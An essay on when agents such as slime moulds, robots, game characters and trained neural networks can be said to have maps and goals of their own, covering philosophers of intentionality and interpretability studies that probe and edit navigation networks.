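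The main experiment used a trap much like the dead end in the five-by-five grid. A U-shaped sheet of dry plastic lay on a dish of jelly between the slime mould and some sugar. The sugar spread through the jelly under the plastic, but the slime mould couldn't cross the dry surface, so the gradient led it into the U. In half the dishes, the researchers used jelly already coated with slime, so the slime mould couldn't tell where it had been. *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been*, Reid's article in The Conversation, gives the average times.

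| | Plain jelly | Jelly coated with slime |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the sugar within 120 hours | 23 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Average time for those that reached it | 57 hours | 75 hours |

Slime moulds spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered when the jelly was coated. The coating might have made it harder for them to sense the sugar, so Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment without the trap. All but one slime mould in each group then reached the sugar, and the coating made no detectable difference to their speed or the time they took.

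The grid shows why a trail helps. Suppose the agent marks each cell it visits, prefers unmarked cells, and among those chooses the one nearest to the goal, ignoring walls. It still enters the dead end at (3,3) and has to go back to (2,3). But now (3,3) has a mark, so the agent moves on to (2,2) or (2,4) instead of returning. From there it goes round the walls and reaches the goal in ten or twelve moves, depending on how it breaks ties. The shortest route takes eight. If every cell had a mark from the start, the agent would go back and forth between (2,3) and (3,3) for ever.

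One reason to doubt that *E. coli* is searching is that it keeps no record of the places it has tried. The slime mould has such a record, which makes it easier to describe its behaviour as a search. The coating made it much worse at reaching the sugar, so we also know it uses the record, even though the record lies outside its body.

### Maps and marks

Ants also leave trails, but they follow them. According to Reid and colleagues, an ant that lays a scent trail between the nest and some food stores its memory of the route in the environment, so it doesn't have to remember the route itself and its nestmates can find the food. The network of trails can be thought of as the colony's collective memory. Biologists call coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy, and Man Without Qualities' *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012) uses the idea to connect the slime mould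 experiment with the debate about extended minds.

Neither kind of trail is a map for the organism that uses it. The walker can sit on her bench and learn from a map where the lighthouse is relative to the harbour. A slime mould can learn from slime only that something has already covered the spot it is touching, and an ant can learn from scent only that other ants have used the path it is on. These traces are marks rather than maps because each gives information only about the place where it lies. A photograph of an ant trail network from above would be a map for the observer but not for the ants.

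*Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a review of single-celled organisms, similarly describes the slime as a possible "self-produced cue". Reid and colleagues do say that slime moulds construct a map when they solve mazes. In those experiments, the slime mould fills the whole maze, then withdraws from the parts without food until a single tube connects two food sources. Calling this a map seems too generous, because a slime mould that already fills every corridor doesn't need to represent them.

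Slime moulds also store some information internally. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on their cognition, describes how tubes near food thicken while more distant ones shrink. The pattern of thick tubes then acts as a memory of where the food was.

A scent trail also gives limited evidence of an ant's goal. An ant that has never visited the food and follows the trail is like robot D on its painted line, unless it starts searching when the trail ends where there is no food.

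### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could often do without maps by using the world as its own model. A robot can sense its surroundings again instead of looking something up in a stored description. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that connected sensors to motors without a central model.

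The advantage is that the world is never out of date, whereas robot B's plan goes out of date as soon as someone moves the dock. Strictly speaking, the world isn't a model of itself, since it doesn't stand for anything and can't be wrong. Brooks means that an agent needs a model less if it can sense what it needs at each moment.

Brooks didn't necessarily mean that a robot should have no representations at all. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after his best-known paper, quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of holding that view. It also quotes his description of what traditional AI researchers expected: an objective model with an entry for each thing in the world. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) considers Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for human-like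 AI.

The approach is limited because a robot can sense only what is within range. Reid and colleagues took their U-shaped trap from robotics, where robots that react only to their immediate surroundings tend to get stuck in it. Such robots could escape once they were given a memory of the ground nearby. Like Brooks's robots, the slime mould navigates without a map, but it first has to change its surroundings by leaving slime on them.

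### A driverless car and its company's map

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, maps each new area before its cars start work there. The maps include lane markings, kerbs, crossings and stop signs. As of June 2026, the company says a car finds its exact position by matching the map to what its sensors detect, instead of relying only on satellite positioning, which can lose its signal. Waymo also tells customers that the car uses the map to plan a route to their destination.

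A map that a car stores and steers by is internal, whoever made it. The company made this one, but Let's Talk Self-Driving, a campaign website about the cars, describes it as "on-board". Whether a map that designers supply can become the agent's own is a separate question from where the map is.

The company still controls the map. Waymo's *Building maps for self driving car* (2016) says that when a car detects a change in the road, it automatically reports it to the mapping team, which can update the map for all the cars. Waymo (2020) adds that the company tests a map before sharing it with the fleet. A car may therefore avoid a closed street it has never visited because another car reported the closure. Avoiding the street is good evidence that the car has a source of information besides its own sensors, but it doesn't show where the map is.

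If a car meets roadworks that aren't on the map, its sensors detect them and it adjusts its driving or its route, so a wrong map is less of a problem for the car than for robot B. Without the map, the car could presumably still detect kerbs and pedestrians, but it would have nothing to match its sensor readings against to find its exact position.

The passenger also has a map, on her phone. After she requests a ride, a green line shows the car's planned route to her and a blue line shows the route to her destination. This is an observer's map, since the car would presumably keep driving if her phone's battery died. But it is far better evidence of where the car is going than the cross on the walker's map, because the lines come from the car's own plan. A map that an agent never uses can still support attributing a goal to the agent, as long as the map reliably reflects whatever does guide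 it.

### Robot C and its server

In robot C's case, only the server reads the floor plan. The people who run the server can change the plan, and a mistake in it can send C the wrong way. If the server loses the plan or the connection fails, C has no route to follow.

Otto decides to go to the museum, looks up the address and works out how to get there, whereas the server makes all the decisions for C. If the server sent the same commands to another robot of the same type in the same position, that robot would drive to the dock instead. In this respect C is more like the muscle in Adams and Aizawa's example, which contracts when the nerve signals it to. This counts against treating the floor plan as part of C, even though C depends on the server at least as much as Otto depends on his notebook. It makes sense to say that the server is trying to get C to the dock, or that C and the server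 together are heading for it, but not that C alone is, because only the server has the dock as a destination.

### A map that several characters share

In many video games, the characters plan their routes on a single navigation map of all the ground they can walk on. Suppose a guard, a thief and a merchant live in a castle. When one of them has to go somewhere, the game searches the map for a route from that character's position to its target. Both the designers and the game can change the map. If the drawbridge collapses, for example, the game removes it from the map.

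From that moment, none of the three tries to cross the drawbridge, even if the merchant is miles away and couldn't have seen it fall. If each character had its own map and could update it only from what it saw, the merchant would walk to the gap and turn back. If the game failed to remove the drawbridge from the map, all three would make the same mistake. If someone deleted the map, they would stand still or walk straight towards their targets, depending on how the designers had handled that case.

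The guard goes to the gate and the thief goes to the treasury because the game stores a separate target for each of them. If someone changes the guard's target, only the guard changes course.

It is less clear whether the map is outside the guard. The map and the guard are both data in the same computer, and the boundary between them depends on how programmers and players divide up the program. The server may also store "dock" as C's target, as the game stores "gate" as the guard's, but C has a body, and the stored target is outside it. The guard has no body apart from the data the game stores about it, so it is natural to count its stored target as part of the guard and to say that the guard itself is heading for the gate.

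## Whether a representation belongs to the agent or to its designers

Robot B steers by a floor plan that engineers made. They measured the warehouse, drew the plan, marked the dock on it and copied the file into B's memory. The plan may represent the warehouse only because the engineers meant it to, just as the word "milk" on a shopping list refers to milk only because people use it that way. If so, the plan means something to the engineers but not to B.

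The destination may also belong to the engineers, as Alexander said of his blue-shooting robot's goal. B is a harder case because it has a mark for the dock and a route planner that uses the mark, but engineers installed both.

### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, John Searle holds that words have only derived intentionality, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. A shopping list has derived content because it means something only because its makers or users assign it a meaning. A shopper's thought of milk has original content, which doesn't depend on such assignment.

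Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a computer cannot get original content just by running a program. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and receive sensible answers, but he understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concluded that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either. He thought putting the computer in a robot would not help. Some of the symbols might then come from a camera and others turn the wheels, but he still wouldn't know what any of them stood for.

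Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. He answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. This persuades only those who already accept that if he doesn't understand Chinese, no system he runs in his head does either.

Searle's argument does not depend on who made the program. If lightning had arranged the same rules in a computer's memory, he would still deny that the computer understood them. He thinks causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals, and he allows that an artificial system, which engineers might one day design, could have it by duplicating the brain's causal powers. So Searle would deny that B's plan has original content because B only runs a program, regardless of who installed it.

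### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, denies that anything has original content, including people. He begins with a drinks machine whose coin tester accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the tester into a state Dennett calls Q. A worthless metal disc sometimes does too, and then we say that the tester has made a mistake. But nothing inside the tester makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and good imitations. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want real money.

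Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 look different from American quarters, but American mints struck them from the same stock, so a standard drinks machine can't tell the two apart. If a company in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts these coins, Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the tester has changed. Dennett says that if the machine had arrived in Panama by accident, its acceptance of the first quarter-balboa would have meant nothing.

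Suppose robot B's owners likewise sell it to a warehouse with the same layout but a washing station in place of the dock, and the buyers choose B because it will drive to the station. By Dennett's reasoning, the mark on the plan now stands for the washing station.

Searle and others who believe in original content can agree with all of this, because they think the states of drinks machines have meaning only figuratively. They disagree with Dennett about people. Dennett imagines that Jones, who knows horses, travels without realising it to a planet where a different species looks just like horses, and sees one of these animals. Dennett's opponents say there must be a fact about whether Jones wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing one of the other animals. Dennett thinks we can only ask what Jones's inner state is for, and that if the answer fits both descriptions,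 there is no further fact.

### The sleeper and her robot

In Dennett's second example, someone who wants to live in the 25th century plans to sleep in a capsule until 2401. She can't count on her descendants to look after the capsule, so she builds a robot around it that can find energy and avoid danger. She can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to make its own plans. It may have to compete or form alliances with other robots, and one of them might persuade it to give up protecting her.

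If nothing that people design can have original content, then this robot's plans have only derived content, however sophisticated they are. Dennett replies that we are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes, because natural selection shaped bodies and brains in ways that helped genes persist. By the same reasoning, if the robot's content is derived from the sleeper's purposes, then ours is derived from our genes.

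One objection is that genes have no purposes that ours could derive from. Dennett answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one effect rather than another without representing either. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. He thinks such facts are enough to give a representation its content, in people as in machines.

The two cases still differ, because the sleeper intended the robot to do something and nobody intended anything for us. If derived content is content that someone assigns, human content isn't derived, because it came from natural selection and nobody assigned it. So Dennett has not shown that our thoughts are like words on a shopping list. His comparison works better against the idea that a state cannot be an agent's own if it exists because it served something else. People's hunger exists because it helped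 their ancestors' genes to spread, but it is still their own.

### From "designed" to "not its own"

The same idea would make many human beliefs somebody else's. A teacher preparing a child for an exam tells the child that Lisbon is in Portugal. The teacher chose the fact for her own reasons, but the belief is now the child's. One could object that the child understood the lesson and might have questioned it, whereas the engineers wrote a file into B's memory. This is a real difference, but it lies in what the child can do with the information. If B could notice that its charging contacts had failed to close, suspect the plan and correct it, the difference would be smaller, even though the engineers would still have installed the plan.

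Suppose that robot E explores the warehouse for a month and makes its own map, and an engineer copies E's whole memory into an identical robot, F. The two robots plan the same routes, make the same mistakes and correct them in the same way. If only origin matters, the map is E's own but not F's. One can accept this, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But then knowing that a map is the robot's own doesn't help us predict what the robot will do, because it only tells us where the map came from.

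"The map means something to the robot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the map has meaning for the robot, or that the robot can recognise that meaning. Dennett accuses the philosopher Fred Dretske of confusing the two. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which gets rid of its rivals for food. The behaviour serves this purpose for the cuckoo, although the cuckoo presumably doesn't know it. B's plan might likewise have meaning for B without B knowing that it has a plan.

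### Learning to rely on a map

Dretske thought that a state becomes the agent's own through learning. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets out Dretske's conditions: an inner state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. It learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that red pellets produce. If that state had not been correlated with red pellets, pecking would not have brought food and the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now causes pecking. A thermostat fails the test because an engineer connected its inner state to the heater.

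Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original content but could not have it when it was first made. On this view, B's plan isn't B's own on the day of delivery. But suppose the engineers had installed two plans, one accurate and one ten years old, and B had learned from its failures to rely on the accurate one. The accurate plan would then guide B because it matches the warehouse and B had learned to use it. Dretske's conditions concern how a state came to control behaviour, not who designed it, so an installed map can meet them.

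Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's view needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and that any such line is arbitrary. The view also rules out inborn beliefs, a consequence Dretske accepted. Dennett replies that natural selection also works by trial and error, so it can give a state meaning over many generations if learning can do so within one lifetime.

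Dennett seems to be right about this. The turtle hatchlings that swim in a suitable direction in each magnetic field may have inherited only a set of responses. But if a turtle did hatch with a map of the Atlantic, it would have the map because its ancestors' maps had matched the ocean well enough to keep them alive. It would be strange to say that the map meant nothing to the turtle until the turtle had learned something.

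### The part that uses the map

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose work Dennett draws on, starts from the part of a system that uses a representation, which she calls the representation's consumer. The consumer's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind have survived or multiplied. The representation stands for whatever must be true for the consumer to perform that function in the usual way.

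A frog's eye sends a signal when a small dark thing moves past, and the frog snaps at it. Snapping has helped frogs survive only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's account the signal stands for food, and a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. In B, the consumer is the route planner, whose function is to get B to a place where it can charge. The planner succeeds only if the dock is where the mark shows it, so the mark stands for the dock and is wrong once someone moves the dock.

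Installed, learned and inherited maps all pass this test. A critic could object that the planner has its function only because engineers gave it one, so the account has just moved the engineers' purposes from the plan to the planner. Unless the critic also denies that the frog's signal belongs to the frog, they must explain why natural selection gives an animal functions of its own but engineers do not give a robot functions of its own.

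### What the agent needs to keep going

Barandiaran and Rama offer such a reason. They derive standards of success and failure from what maintains an organism now, and they think natural selection is the wrong place to look for them. A heart is supposed to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need blood to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn. Cars and tables don't maintain themselves in this way.

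They extend this to behaviour. A habit strengthens itself through repetition. One habit alone is more like a parasite than a subject, they say, but a web of habits that depend on one another can do well or badly as a whole. Behaviour within such a web is directed at a goal if the agent starts the action in relation to the goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and either ends it by registering success or giving up in a coherent way, or persists because it has not yet succeeded.

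Driving to the dock looks like self-maintenance, because B would stop working without charging. But a living thing falls apart when it stops maintaining itself, while B can sit unused for a year and then work as before. B also makes none of its own parts. Its installed map therefore probably fails the test, whereas a migrating bird's inherited map would pass if it led the bird to food. A learned map would do better than an installed one if using it had become part of a set of habits that sustained one another.

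An agent's own goals may not have to help sustain it. A mountaineer, for example, may die on a climb she has planned for years. Barandiaran and Rama can reply that the climb helps sustain her way of life, even if it endangers her body. That reply is reasonable, but if sustaining a way of life is enough, it is less clear why a robot would have to be alive to have goals of its own.

### Acting for the sake of what comes next

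Butlin accepts that learning is necessary but thinks Dretske's conditions cover too many systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct ones. A pattern of activity inside it might occur when it processes pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda", because training preserved the connections that produced correct answers. The pattern meets all three conditions, yet AlexNet pursues no goal. Butlin says that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but that to have a goal, a system must also learn to act in certain ways because of what those actions lead to later.

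Reinforcement learning can produce this. Suppose that robot E gets 10 points for reaching the dock and has to pass a corner on the way. For each move, E stores an estimate, Q, of the points that the move will lead to. After each move it calculates an error:

error = R + γ × Q(best next move) − Q(this move)

R is the number of points E has just received, and γ makes later points count for less, for example 0.9 times as much. All the estimates start at 0, and for simplicity E corrects the whole error each time. On the first trip, moving to the corner earns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0. Moving from the corner to the dock earns 10, so that estimate rises to 10. On the second trip, moving to the corner still earns nothing, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for that move rises to 9, so E now values going to the corner because of where it can go from there.

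Robot B fails Butlin's test. He says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is not enough for agency because it involves no learning. But a robot that has learned in the right way remains an agent even if its engineers then stop it from learning any more. A second robot trained to copy the first one's every choice from a list of correct answers would not be an agent, even though the two would behave identically.

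Butlin relies on history because, he argues, AlexNet and a game-playing program trained by rewards both do little reasoning when they act, so it is hard to distinguish them by looking only at what happens at that moment. This argument doesn't count against B, which compares whole routes before it moves. In his conclusion, Butlin writes that an agent's dispositions must come from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to what actions lead to, and B's planner reasons in this way. It would be odd if B lacked a goal only because its engineers had supplied what it would otherwise have learned by exploring.

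Butlin adds that he isn't trying to define what it is to have a goal in mind. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) comes closer to that question, treating goals as representations that control rational behaviour and combine with one another, as when someone wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. If B can combine "reach the dock" with "keep off the wet floor" and find a route that does both, its installed mark seems to have both features.

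### Two simulated creatures

Larissa Albantakis looks at how a system's parts affect one another to judge whether a representation belongs to the system or to its designers. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures that had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each had a brain of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four in between. In 50 runs of 60,000 generations each, a program kept the more successful creatures and varied their brains at random. Creatures with perfect scores evolved in 13 runs. In six of these the brain contained feedback loops, while in the others signals passed only one way, from the sensors towards the motors.

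The description "It tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits all the creatures with perfect scores equally well. But the program selected them by this rule, and Albantakis doubts that we can learn anything about the creatures themselves from it. She also doubts that we can find their goals by measuring how well their brain states match features of the environment, because an observer has to choose the features, and the creature may not use the match.

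She therefore considers only what each element's state implies about the states of other elements. For example, an element that switches on only if both of its inputs were on has four possible input combinations. If the element is on, only one is possible, which gives 2 bits of information. If it is off, three remain possible, which gives about 0.4 bits. This information depends on how the element works and not on anyone's description of the blocks.

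Albantakis uses integrated information theory, which defines a quantity called Φ. Roughly, Φ is how much information a system loses when it is divided into parts where the division does least damage. In a one-way brain, Φ is zero because at least one part isn't affected by the rest. Albantakis concludes that such a brain is only a cascade of switches, with no unified system for which a goal could mean anything. In one of the brains with loops, two elements form a tiny unified system. She claims that this creature meets a condition for having goals of its own, not that it has them.

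By this test, E and F are equal, because copying a memory into an identical machine leaves its causal structure the same. Whether a map is installed, learned or inherited also makes no difference. However, Albantakis accepts that a one-way brain with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task. Two robots could then navigate equally well with the same map, even though the map would be meaningful for only one of them. Even a high Φ wouldn't show that the robot's map was about the warehouse. At most, we can use her condition to determine whether there is a unified agent to own the map.

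| Condition for ownership | Installed map | Learned map | Inherited animal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske: learning gave it control | Only if the robot learned to rely on it | Yes, if what it indicates explains its control | No |
| Millikan: a consumer uses it in performing its function | Yes, if functions from designers count | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin: the agent learned from what its actions led to | No | Yes, if learned in this way | It has a function, but probably gives no goal |
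| Barandiaran and Rama: it serves self-maintenance | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| Albantakis: the system is causally unified | Depends on the robot's circuits | Depends on the robot's circuits | Depends on the animal's brain |

Dretske and Butlin explain well how an agent can come to have a goal that nobody gave it, but they are less convincing when they deny goals to agents that acquired them in another way. Millikan's condition fits the three maps best, because it explains how each map can be wrong by the standard of what its user needs, without requiring us to know whether the agent is alive, conscious or unified. The condition supports saying that the map guides B and means something in B's workings, but not that B cares whether it reaches the dock.

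### When the scientist supplies the meaning

Researchers can easily see information in a map that the agent doesn't use. Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, warn that scientists who study cognitive maps may insert their own cognition into their models. A researcher finds brain activity that correlates with landmarks, calls it a map and then uses the map to explain how the animal finds its way. If she doesn't say how the brain reads the map, her explanation still relies on a smaller reader inside the animal's head, and in practice that reader is the researcher herself. The title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake cannot include a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients.

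Guest and Martin say that a model should work the same way whoever is running it. We can apply a similar test to robot B. If someone replaced the word "dock" with "X17" everywhere in B's plan and program, a visitor reading the plan would no longer know where B was going. B would drive exactly as before, because it uses only the position of the mark and the mark's connections to other places. If B needed an engineer to look at the plan and choose the route, the engineer would be doing the navigating.

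This test also shows how a map can explain behaviour without someone inside the agent to read it. B's planner adds up the lengths of aisles and picks the smallest total, which requires no understanding of what an aisle is. The warning is more serious for rats, where researchers understand much less about how the brain gets from place cells to movement. Guest and Martin recommend treating the cognitive map as an ability that scientists still have to explain, rather than as the explanation.

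### Where a map is and who made it

The maps discussed so far differ in both location and origin.

| | The agent made it | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Robot E's learned map | Robot B's installed plan |
| Outside the agent | Otto's notebook | The server's plan for robot C, and arguably the map that game characters share |

An inherited map would be inside the animal, but neither the animal nor anyone else made it, so it fits neither category. A map can also gradually go from being the designers' to being the agent's. If B corrects the engineers' map as it works, then after a year 30 of the 40 aisles on it might come from B's own measurements. As with Fodor's objection to Dretske, we couldn't identify which correction made the map B's.

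### Whether a game character could matter

In a game, the designers usually supply the character's map, its target and the character itself. Brian Tomasik nevertheless argues, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, that such characters may matter morally to a tiny degree. He says that animals and game characters are both made of many simple physical operations and differ in complexity rather than in kind. Some characters find paths to a target, choose between actions and act to preserve their "hit points", a number that falls when they are damaged. Tomasik regards these as faint versions of what happens in animals, and suggests that the characters' sentience might be tiny compared with a human's. He thinks characters would have a stronger claim if they learned from rewards and could represent experiences as good or bad, but most can't do this.

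The fact that designers wrote the character's program doesn't affect this argument. A better objection is that a quality can vary by degree and still be absent from some things. Eyesight varies from one animal to another, but a stone has none. The names that designers choose can also mislead us. If they renamed the guard's hit points "paint", the game would run as before, but fewer players would feel sorry for the guard when the number fell. Tomasik could answer that the number's effects matter more than its name, since values in an animal's brain also work through their effects on other processes, but this leaves open which effects are enough for something to matter.

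Tomasik is cautious about inferring moral importance from goal-directed behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance is useful for predicting some game characters, but it also works for load balancers, which share out requests among servers, and for query optimisers, which look for the quickest way to search a database. Tomasik says its usefulness doesn't obviously give us a reason to care about these systems. Anyone who thinks it is a reason to care about the guard should be prepared to care a tiny bit about query optimisers and corporations too.

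## Reading internal maps out of artificial navigators

An engineer can check whether robot B's plan shows the dock by opening the file. Many newer navigators are neural networks, which have no such file. Training has adjusted their thousands or millions of connections, and nobody gave them a map. If one of them has a map, it must be in the network's activity, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard could not tell from connection strengths alone which task a network had learned, but researchers have had more success with activity.

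### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information out of a network's activity. Suppose that a robot's network has only two units. A probe might estimate the robot's position like this:

metres east of the door = 3 × (first unit) − (second unit) + 4

If the units' activity is 2 and 5, the estimate is 5 metres. To find the numbers in the formula, researchers record the network's activity while the robot is in many known places, and choose the numbers that give the smallest errors. They then test the probe on recordings they did not use for training. This is a linear probe, which only multiplies and adds. Other probes are small neural networks and can find information in more complicated patterns.

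A probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the agent that gets through mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall also receives its coordinates. The coordinates may affect the activity of many units, and a probe could decode them from that activity, but the agent would take the same route without them.

The probe may also compute some of the information it reports. If the network stores only a list of its moves, such as three steps east, one west and two east, a probe that can add will report that the agent is four steps east of where it started, even though the network never computed that position. Researchers can reduce this risk by using simple probes and by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the trained network is little evidence of what training produced.

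### Editing the activity

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe can read by changing the network's activity and watching what the agent does. They can replace some of the activity with activity recorded in another situation (patching), add a pattern that represents a different place, or remove a pattern.

The robot's route has to change to match the edit. Suppose researchers edit the network's activity so that it should represent the dock as south instead of north. If the robot then drives south, the edited activity probably represents the dock's position for the robot, but if it drives in circles, the edit may just have damaged the network. Researchers can compare the result with a random edit of the same size, which should not send the robot south.

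A failed edit is harder to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places. Changing one copy may then have no effect, even though the network uses the information.

### Blind agents that form maps

In an early study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reward to train neural networks to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, and they had a general-purpose memory but no component for making maps.

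The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in houses they had never been in. Their efficiency was 62.9 per cent, where the shortest route scores 100 and a failure scores 0. A simple rule, heading for the goal and following any wall in the way, scored 46 per cent even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

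The agents always received the goal's coordinates and their own, so they did not have to work out where the goal was. In this respect they were like desert ants with a perfect home vector. They had no information about walls except what they could infer when an attempted move failed.

The researchers trained a decoder to draw each house's open floor from an agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the area either one covered. Drawings from trained agents' memories scored an average of 32.5 per cent, and those from untrained networks scored 12.5 per cent. If the drawing and the plan each covered 100 squares, a score of 32.5 per cent would mean that about 49 squares overlapped. The maps were rough, but training had clearly improved them.

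Wijmans and colleagues also copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent cut out the first agent's detours and reached an efficiency of 85 per cent. Second agents that began with an empty memory are a better baseline than the first agent, and their efficiency was 13 points lower. The copied memory helped just as much on the return from goal to start, where a list of turns would not obviously help as much.

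However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so it was a kind of probe. The transplant shows that the memory contained enough information for shortcuts, and the tests with shorter memories show that the first agent relied on past experience. Neither result shows that the first agent used the particular floor plan that the decoder produced.

The same method produced no conclusive evidence of maps in agents that could see depth, although sighted agents usually take more efficient routes. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows simpler solutions. If so, these agents may be looking at the world instead of storing it, as Brooks recommended. Or they may have maps that the decoder could not read.

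### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that could see the whole maze, so the interesting question was how it represented its target. Other researchers had trained it on mazes with a piece of cheese somewhere in the top right corner, so nobody watching it during training could have told whether its goal was the cheese or the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

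Mini and colleagues correctly predicted the agent's choice 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes divided. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 rows and 16 columns. In 11 of these grids, the activity was high at the place corresponding to the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those grids with activity from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the dividing point in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The grids therefore mainly carried the cheese's position, but they also influenced the move in some other way.

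They then changed a single number, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze, but less often when that part was far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. So the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

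This is good evidence of a marked target, which a map alone does not provide, because the edit changed where the network went without changing the walls. The edit could still be described as giving the network either a new goal or a false belief about where the cheese was. The second description seems better, since the network normally uses these grids to track cheese.

### Good directions from a bad street map

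Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a reason to distrust both good behaviour and good probe results in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. Each network was given a start and a destination and had to produce the turns.

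Nearly all the turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent on an untrained network.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the outputs were consistent with a single street map. Two taxis that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination can continue in the same ways. The network trained on random walks treated such pairs alike only about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes did so about a tenth of the time. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions with errors added at the same rate was much more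 accurate, so occasional errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the taxis' turns with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows how often the whole route remained valid.

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
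| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not come close to recovering the street map. But their tests, like the questions Richens and colleagues put to an agent, used only outputs, and a wrong turn can have causes other than a faulty map.

### The right map, the wrong place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could decode 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. For intersections left out of the probe's training, they could also predict with 89.2 per cent accuracy where a given turn would lead. The network therefore represented how intersections were connected as well as which one the taxi was at.

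The researchers tested whether the network uses its patterns for intersections with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the pattern for that intersection and add the pattern for the one a block east of the destination. If the network uses these patterns, it should now send the taxi west. In 200 such tests, it chose the move that suited the new intersection 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

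The network also had a pattern that represented the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set this pattern to a chosen direction, the taxi typically stayed within about 18 degrees of that direction over the next 12 moves. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

They attribute the impossible streets to confusion about where the taxi is. The network stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that is legal at the other intersection. A driver with a perfect street map would make the same kind of mistake if she thought she was two blocks from where she really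 was.

Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of legal rides in the map-drawing test from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In their version of the detour test, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. These gains support their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Either their correction was incomplete or the network has other problems.

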